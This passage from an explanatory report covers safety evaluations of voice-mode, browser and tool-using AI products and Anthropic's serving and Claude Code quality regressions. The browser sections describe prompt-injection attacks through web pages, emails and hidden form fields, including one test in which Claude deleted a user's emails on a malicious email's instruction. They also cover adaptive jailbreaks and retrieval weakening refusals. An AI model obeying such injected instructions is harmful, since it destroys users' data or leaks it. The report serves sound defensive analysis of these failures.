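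Gemini-3-Pro did better, responding appropriately to 39.5% of the children. When the researchers added the sentence "The speaker is a child" to a written version of each request, its score rose to 85.0%. Since it could recognise 83.1% of the children's voices, most of its failures came from not using information it could extract from the sound. With angry speakers, however, a written description of the anger raised its score only from 16.3% to 32.0%, so it often failed to calm the speaker even when told about the anger.

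A cautious answer earned no credit unless it mentioned the child, the slurred speech or whatever else made the request risky. This requirement may conflict with other safety training. OpenAI had taught GPT-4o to avoid unfounded guesses about speakers, and a model that learns to say little about people's voices may be less likely to point out that somebody sounds drunk.

Some newer models can use background audio well. When a user asked about a private matter and other people were audible nearby, GPT-4o's audio version answered directly 91.5% of the time, while Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases.

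Wang and colleagues also tested whether synthetic speech had distorted their results. Three adults recorded the scripts for several conditions, including angry speech and conversations with bystanders, and no average score changed by more than 3.2 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the tests of child speakers or slurred speech with human recordings. They also had to leave out GPT-4o's audio version, which OpenAI had phased out by then.

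### Voice and emotional reliance

A safe answer may affect people differently when they hear it in a human-sounding voice than when they read it. For example, testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive when spoken. In an OpenAI study with more than 3,800 participants, audio clips from GPT-4o changed political opinions 78% as much as clips by people, and conversations with it changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. These figures compare an artificial voice with human ones, so they do not show whether GPT-4o is more persuasive in speech than in text.

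OpenAI also noticed early users talking as if they had formed a bond with the model. One said, "This is our last day together." The company considered such remarks harmless but wanted to study use over longer periods.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, with instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also varied whether participants discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

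Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, both voice groups ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than the text group. On a 1-to-5 dependence scale, the estimated difference was 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages shrank as daily use increased. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more compulsive use of the chatbot than text was.

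Comparing voice and text at equal levels of use probably makes voice look better than it would in practice. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot when it had an engaging voice, 5.56 when it had a neutral voice, and 4.35 when they used text. If voice makes people talk for longer and longer use increases dependence, the comparison leaves out that part of voice's effect. However, the trial did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, and people who were already becoming dependent may have chosen to use it more.

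The voice versions also had their own system prompts, which changed the content of their answers, so the groups differed in more than sound. Automated classifiers labeled 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing, perhaps because others could not overhear them. The engaging voice ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14% of messages, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice mode may have cut people off before they finished their thoughts.

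The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either form of ChatGPT increased or reduced loneliness. The results also predate the more flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025.

### GPT-Live in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live, a family of models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that the voice model can use a stronger model, such as GPT-5.5, for harder tasks. Developers can also pair the voice model with GPT-6 Astra, according to *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*. OpenAI's voice system can therefore involve several models again, but the model that talks to the user no longer depends on a separate transcription program.

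OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests based on synthetic speech and on real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The table compares the safety scores of GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, with those of its predecessor (higher is better).

| Subject | Real recordings: old model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: old model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
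|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 improved by 19 points with synthetic speech but fell by six with real recordings. The fall was not statistically significant, but the real recordings do not confirm the improvement. The synthetic prompts target clearer risks. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may repeatedly push the model towards an unsafe answer.

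Both tests probably favour GPT-Live. OpenAI built them around situations that the old model handled poorly, so they give less weight to requests that it handled well, which are the only ones on which the new model can produce a negative flip. The company also transcribed the real recordings before generating the replies, and does not make clear whether the model still received the original sound. If it received only the transcript, the test left out tone and background noise.

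OpenAI had testers try child-like voices, requests to identify speakers and disturbances in the audio. It says later rounds of testing confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it publishes no scores for these tests. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell how far noise or interruptions weaken the safety behaviour of ChatGPT's voice mode, two years after OpenAI first reported the problem.

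## Adding a web browser: ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome in 2025

Voice mode let GPT-4o hear and speak, but the model could still only hold a conversation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released products that let a model use a web browser to click buttons, fill in forms and work inside the user's accounts. Strangers could now try to steer the model through web pages and emails, and a mistake by the model could delete files or spend money. Experiments have also found that some models refuse fewer harmful requests once they have documents or tools, even when nobody is attacking them.

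### How a tool call works

A language model can only produce output such as text, so it uses a browser by writing requests that other software carries out. For example, if a user asks a model to look up the last train from Leiden to Delft and email the time to a friend, the model writes requests to find the time and send the email, and the other software carries them out.

1. The harness gives the model the user's request and a specification of each tool: its name, what it does and which inputs it needs.
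2. The model writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it asks the browser to open the railway's timetable.
3. The harness recognises the format and runs the browser.
4. The harness adds the content of the page to the conversation, and the model continues from there. It may call the email tool next.

By the last step, the model's context (everything it processes when choosing the next token) contains the system prompt, the user's request and the railway's page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* confirms that web content enters Claude's context. The harness can label each part, and training can teach the model which parts to obey. But the model processes all of them with the same weights, so an instruction on the page can influence it much as the user's instruction does, which makes prompt injection possible.

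Ordinary software has a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the program's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. Training and filters can make attacks succeed less often, but they don't rule them out.

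Tools also let a model act on its mistakes. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a test in which a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but doing so does not bring back deleted emails or reverse a payment.

### How one more tool multiplies the cases

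A model with *n* tools can make *k* calls in *n*ᵏ sequences. With five tools there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four calls, and with six there are 6⁴ = 1,296. The sixth tool appears in 671 of these, so a tester who only repeated the old tests would miss more than half of the sequences. For ten calls, adding the sixth tool raises the total from about 9.8 million to 60.5 million.

These figures leave out the inputs and results of each call, and a web page can contain almost anything. However, many sequences are pointless, and a failure often depends on only one or two calls. The growth is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a new tool will cause, but it does mean testers can only try a sample.

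When a programmer adds a conventional plug-in that prints postage labels to a web shop, they decide in advance that the shop will call it after payment, with the parcel's address and weight. This adds one path to test, plus a few branches for errors such as an unknown address. A customer cannot make the shop issue a refund by asking for one in the address field, unless the programmer has made a mistake. By contrast, a model with tools chooses each call while it is working, and the last page it read can affect its choice.

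Large conventional programs also have more combinations of parts than anyone can test. But engineers can often keep two parts separate and test each alone, whereas everything in a model's context can affect its next call.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that it combined two earlier products: deep research, which writes reports from many sources, and Operator, which uses a browser visually. It could also run code in a terminal and read from services such as Google Drive. The agent also used a new model from the o3 family, so the tools alone may not explain how the agent differed from earlier products.

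The usual chat safety tests raised little concern. The agent matched o3 on a standard set of prohibited requests, generally did better on a harder set, and resisted jailbreaks about equally well. Tests of prompt injection in the visual browser were less reassuring, and the table shows how often each model resisted the attack.

| Attack | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
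| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the model must first fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than Operator with o3 at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data. It also refused 89% of risky financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for Operator. These tests measured the model without the product's other safeguards, such as asking for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and pausing if the user leaves while it is working in a bank account.

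OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory in the agent at launch, because an attacker might use prompt injection to extract stored information. Memory was already part of ChatGPT, but combining it with a browser created a new way to steal data.

Browsing also made some old tests less informative. A model that can search the web may find the answer online, so a high score no longer proves that it can solve the problem. Better research can even lower a score if the answer key is wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the agent got 91.4% right and o3 with browsing got 95.4%. OpenAI checked the agent's answers and found that some pointed to possible flaws in the answer key.

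#### Biological risk

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classified as having High capability for biological risk. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company judged that several small improvements together might have put the agent over it.

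Part of the evidence came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals. The agent performed at about o3's level on tasks where searching and combining sources helped little, but better where it helped a lot. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. But it had also chosen 15 hard virology questions in a similar way, and the agent failed those just as o3 did. This suggests that the agent's gains came more from better research than from better knowledge of biology.

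Seven other experts thought the agent could cut days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. They also found that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and that some of the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent had been working through long chains of searches and code, but it began to answer after one short step, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. An evaluation of an online product can therefore become outdated before the testers have finished.

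OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and also added two automatic checks. A fast classifier looks for biological content in the user's messages, the tool calls and the answers. It passes what it finds to a reasoning model, which decides whether the answer is safe to show. In tests, the classifier caught 96% of biological content. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of its alarms were false.

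### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, which it now calls Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 paying users in August 2025. The extension can read pages, click and type in the user's browser. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested it on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. For four browser-specific attack types in a separate test, such as those using form fields invisible to people, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

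The developer Simon Willison (2025) called the 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, a user who encountered ten would have a 70% chance of falling victim to at least one. However, the rate applies only to deliberate attacks, which most web pages do not contain. Anthropic also ran the tests in an autonomous mode in which Claude asks for permission less often, so the results do not measure the risk in the more cautious default mode.

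Anthropic extended the test version to all paid plans in December 2025 and made the extension generally available in August 2026. By then, no attack in its original test succeeded against its newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time, and adding the strongest safeguards from that month reduced the rate only to 16.7%. Against Opus 5, they succeeded 3.8% of the time without safeguards and never with the newest ones. Against Fable 5, another current model, they succeeded 0.3% of the time with safeguards.

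The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is meaningful because both faced the same test. The pilot's 11.2% and Opus 5's 3.8% are not comparable, because the attacks were different and Anthropic had replaced the model that graded the results. The original test had become too easy, partly because Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library and trains later models on them. This training should help against similar attacks, but new ones may still work.

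Published attack success rates for the same model can differ widely. An Anthropic support page gives a rate below 0.08% for known attack techniques against the company's browser extension with Opus 4.8. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, The Decoder reports. Attackers can usually try more than once, so a rate for single attempts may understate the danger.

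According to The Decoder, the July 2026 system card for Opus 5 also reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for whatever still works instead of choosing attacks at random. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

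Claude has also gained more freedom as its defences have improved. In 2025 Anthropic described user permissions as the first line of defence. Since August 2026, a classifier has compared each planned action with the user's request and automatically approved it if it seems safe, although users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Fewer users will now see a harmful action before it happens, so safety depends more on the classifier.

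### The same model with and without documents

Tools may also weaken a model's refusals even when the web pages it reads are harmless. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same harmful questions with and without access to documents. Many of these studies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program supplies the documents.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, each with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain only part of the increase, because 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs did not contain a harmful answer. When GPT-4o received only safe paragraphs, 11.4% of its answers were still unsafe, compared with 3.6% without retrieval.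 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe answers changed little, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Some models used harmless information to produce harmful content. One was given documents on countering climate change denial and wrote a misleading speech promoting it. Others added harmful details from their own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources does not resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the documents may not account for the whole effect.

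Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to web search in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, originally titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*. They tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the software. Instructing the models to consider safety often restored some refusals.

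For Llama 3.2, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and more documents or better search made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. They also describe a steady decline as access widens from Wikipedia to the web, but not all their results fit that pattern. On another set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 85% with Wikipedia and either 85% or 89% with web search.

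In a more recent experiment, the effect of retrieval depended on which text was retrieved. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves, so the quality of the search could not affect the results. They tested models with no documents, with documents that contained the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often three of their five models answered a harmful question correctly.

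| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model became more dangerous when given documents containing the answer and safer when given random documents. Documents on the same topic had varying effects, and when automatic judges rated the answers for harm, these documents clearly increased harmful answers only in Qwen. The low rates of harmful answers with random documents may overstate the models' safety, since a model may decline only because it cannot find the answer in the documents.

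Together, the studies indicate that retrieval can weaken refusals even without an attack or a harmful document, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on what it retrieves. This is a narrower claim than their titles suggest. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and one of the strongest commercial models of its time was hardly affected.

### Tool specifications and science agents

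Giving a model tools may make it refuse harmful requests less often, even before it reads any documents. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent with tools. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Pan and colleagues then looked for the part of the agent's context that caused this. They measured how well the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the agent, and adding the tool specifications caused most of the drop. Developers usually write these specifications in a structured format with brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting them as plain text raised the score to 0.885, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to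 0.776. The researchers suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate the format with taking action.

This finding led to a safeguard in which the model first classifies a request using plain-text descriptions of the tools, and receives the structured descriptions only if it classifies the request as safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5%.

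Commercial models can also become less safe inside a harness. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, running each model alone and in five harnesses for scientific research. They made each request directly and also had an automated attacker rephrase it in response to the model's answers.

| Model | Direct requests: largest rise in success with a harness | Adaptive attack: success against model alone | Adaptive attack: success with a harness |
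|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | none | 2% | 8–30% |

With direct requests, the problem shrank with each newer model and disappeared in GPT-6-Luna. But the adaptive attack still worked better against GPT-6-Luna in every harness than against the model alone. Results also differed greatly between harnesses. The 70-point rise for GPT-5.2 came from DrugAgent, while STELLA caused no increase with direct requests. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once, and they do not know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or surrounding software changes.

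### Capability gains without new weights

Tools can also make a model more capable. Developers and regulators mostly test a model before its release, assuming that its training largely determines what it can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this approach works less well as more of the progress comes from sources other than training.

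They distinguish three main sources of such progress. Inference gain comes from using more computing power on each answer, which has allowed a small Qwen model to match larger ones such as o3-mini. Systems gain comes from additions such as tools and harnesses. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists yet. Asset gain comes from resources the developer does not have, such as a government's classified data. A developer cannot anticipate everything others will build around its model, and a successful harness can spread freely once its design is public.

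One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems relied on models that were among the best of their time, so testing those models would still be the most effective safeguard. Goemans and colleagues agree that such testing remains necessary, but reply that cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best systems still depend on the best models.

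Another objection is that the alternatives are impractical. Regulators could supervise companies that build on models, or ask cloud providers to watch for misuse, but there are many such companies, and monitoring customers raises legal and technical problems. The researchers accept that some of these ideas may not work yet, but argue that it is better to prepare now than to wait until testing models has clearly failed.

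Their argument is more persuasive for specialised systems than for every added tool. They say that most products built on models do not extend what the best AI can do. Lee and colleagues found only modest gains from their harnesses. GPT-5.2 answered 62% of 50 difficult science questions on its own and 70% in the best harness, a difference of four questions. Goemans and colleagues' definition of systems gain also includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which does change the weights.

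But a harness can increase risk without making the model more capable. GPT-5.2 could already give some help with harmful chemistry requests, and in some harnesses it refused less often. A capability test would not detect this change.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's supplier can change the tool without changing the model or the harness. Suppose a company approves an outside calendar tool in March, and the company's harness fetches the tool's specification from the supplier. In May the supplier adds a function for sharing events with people outside the company. The model reads the new specification and may use the function the same day, although nobody at the company has changed anything.

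Conventional programs also depend on outside services that can change, but they still call only the functions their programmers chose, and they often fail visibly if a service replies in a new format. A model can usually interpret the new format and continue, which makes the change harder to notice. If the findings of Pan and colleagues apply to the company's model, even rewriting the specification for the same function could affect which requests the model refuses.

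The company could save a checksum of the approved specification and, whenever the specification changes, block the tool until somebody has tested the new version. This would catch the new sharing function, but not a change on the supplier's servers that left the specification the same.

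## Claude in 2025 and 2026: worse answers from unchanged weights

In August 2025, and again from March 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. Each time, the company traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. The 2025 changes were in how the model was served, and the 2026 changes were in the harness and settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Most were mistakes that any software company might make, but Claude kept answering while they were in effect, so Anthropic took days or weeks to find them.

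### Three serving faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use it through Anthropic or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected different parts of this system at overlapping times.

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could process a million tokens at once, and a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the same servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

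About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request were independent, even the initial misrouting rate of 0.8% would give a user a 30% chance of this after 45 requests. But the routing was "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually did too. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

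The second fault came from a wrong configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back. A program can easily detect stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

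### How the likeliest token could disappear

The third fault could exclude the best next token. To avoid nonsense, the software that runs Claude keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%, and picks one of them at random. Suppose three tokens remain, with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the fault removes the first, which would have been picked 90% of the time, the software picks one of the other two instead, with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

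Finding the likeliest tokens takes time because the model is spread over many chips. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which may make mistakes about the least likely tokens but should always find the likeliest. The fault developed as follows:

1. In December 2024 engineers discovered that the TPU software occasionally dropped the likeliest token at temperature 0. They added a workaround for that case.
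2. In August 2025 they found the cause. Claude computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then disagree about which token was likeliest. For example, 0.4512 and 0.4506 are different numbers in 32 bits, but in the 16-bit format they round to the same value.
3. On 26 August Anthropic released new code that fixed this disagreement. The engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
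4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The engineers did not know about the second bug, so they had no reason to test for it when they removed the workaround. CrowdStrike's wildcards had similarly hidden a missing input until the company released a pattern without a wildcard.

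Anthropic first observed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which they found was no longer too slow to use.

A crash dump led CrowdStrike's engineers to one entry in a list, but Anthropic's engineers were dealing with a bug that could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

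### Variation between correct answers

Even a correctly working server can give different answers to the same question at temperature 0, mainly because batch size affects how the server rounds numbers. This harmless variation makes real faults harder to recognise.

A server with few requests may split each long sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, whereas with many requests it can leave each sum to a single core. This changes the order of the additions but not the numbers being added.

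Thinking Machines Lab showed that this can happen even when the hardware behaves consistently. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results every time. But when the researchers multiplied one row alone and then as part of a large batch, the results for that row differed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server can therefore be deterministic for a given batch while a user's answer still depends on which batch the request joins.

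Most of these differences are too small to matter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the text may diverge from that point on. In the lab's Feynman experiment, the most common of the 80 different answers appeared in 78 of the 1,000 runs. In a speed test with a smaller model, fixing the order of additions increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the lab's fix into SGLang in September 2025.

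Later work suggests that numerical variation can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which the accuracy of reasoning models changed with the batch size, the number and type of GPUs, and the number format. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling was not the cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities instead of finished texts, so it can study numerical variation even at temperatures above 0, where random sampling would make the texts differ anyway.

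Fixing the order of additions would not have given Anthropic identical answers everywhere. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this works only if the hardware and serving software stay the same, while real deployments often mix several kinds. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network, other people's requests can affect which parts process a given token.

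With three kinds of chip, Anthropic instead aims for answers of the same quality on each. Quality is an average over many answers, and a small fault can disappear in it. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the expected score falls by 0.64 points. But the standard error of the score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

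√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points. To make the drop twice as large as the standard error of the difference between two runs, Anthropic would need over 31,000 independent questions in each run. Putting the same questions to both versions would reduce the number. But a misrouted request can still get a correct answer, which would increase it.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the 2025 faults

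Before changing its servers, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed tests. Engineers also checked some answers by hand and released changes to a small group first. These checks did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a faulty token causes a syntax error, for instance, a coding agent may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test. The session is slower and clumsier for the user, but the test score does not reflect this.

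Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the bad answers.

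On 9 September, Anthropic described two of the faults on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025). The full explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

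### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second series of complaints was about Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. The table combines the dates in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) with those in its release notes.

| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Checks before release |
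|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April for some customers, 20–24 April for others | Evaluations found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a pause | 26 March | 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, use by staff |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Weeks of internal testing, with no regressions in the evaluations used |

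#### Reasoning effort

Effort is a setting that influences how long Claude reasons about a task. More reasoning generally improves the result but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high. Claude sometimes reasoned so long that the program appeared frozen, so the company changed the default to medium.

Anthropic announced this change in a message in the program and in a release note, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, which recommends medium effort as a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But when Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News as bcherny, one developer replied that he had learned of it only after the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and that he had lost perhaps a day. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but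 most users stayed on medium.

The tests had correctly measured a small loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Medium effort can still suit some models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as the API's default for that later model.

#### The caching bug

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so it can use its earlier conclusions in later steps. The server also keeps a cache of the work it has already done on the conversation, so the next request takes less computation. After a long pause, the server discards the cache and has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to make that restart faster by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

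The program instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. Suppose Claude works out in the morning that changing a payment file would break refunds, so it edits a different file. The developer takes a lunch break, then asks for another fix. Claude can still see the morning's edit but not the reason for it, so it may now change the payment file. Users described such sessions as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing its cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their usage limits sooner.

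Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave the faulty code to Claude for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

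Anthropic called sessions with a long pause a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. If many developers work like this, the tests left out a normal way of using the product.

#### The length limits

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic prepared several measures to make it more concise. One was a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. Anthropic did not list the new line in the release notes for 16 April.

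While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release. It says the limits harmed coding when combined with other prompt changes, so testing the line alone might have underestimated the damage.

### How the changes overlapped

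Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline because each change affected different users at different times. Its own release notes make the pattern even more uneven than its explanation does. The explanation says that Anthropic reversed the effort change on 7 April. But Anthropic's *Changelog* restores high effort on that date only for Team and Enterprise customers and those using the API or a cloud service. Anthropic's summary of the releases of 20–24 April then lists the same correction for Pro and Max subscribers. Two colleagues on different plans could therefore have had quite different experiences:

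| Period in 2026 | Developer on a Team plan | Developer on a Max plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| 26 March – 6 April | Medium effort; lost reasoning after long pauses | Medium effort; lost reasoning after long pauses |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning after long pauses | Medium effort; lost reasoning after long pauses |
| 10–15 April | None of the three changes | Medium effort |
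| 16–19 April | Length limits | Length limits; medium effort with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 |

The table applies only if both developers kept the default settings and installed each update immediately. A developer who never left a session idle, or who had manually raised the effort level, would have seen a pattern different from both.

On 26 March, the day the caching bug appeared, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster during busy hours. VentureBeat reports that the company expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. A subscriber who ran out early that week could not easily tell whether the new policy or the bug was the cause.

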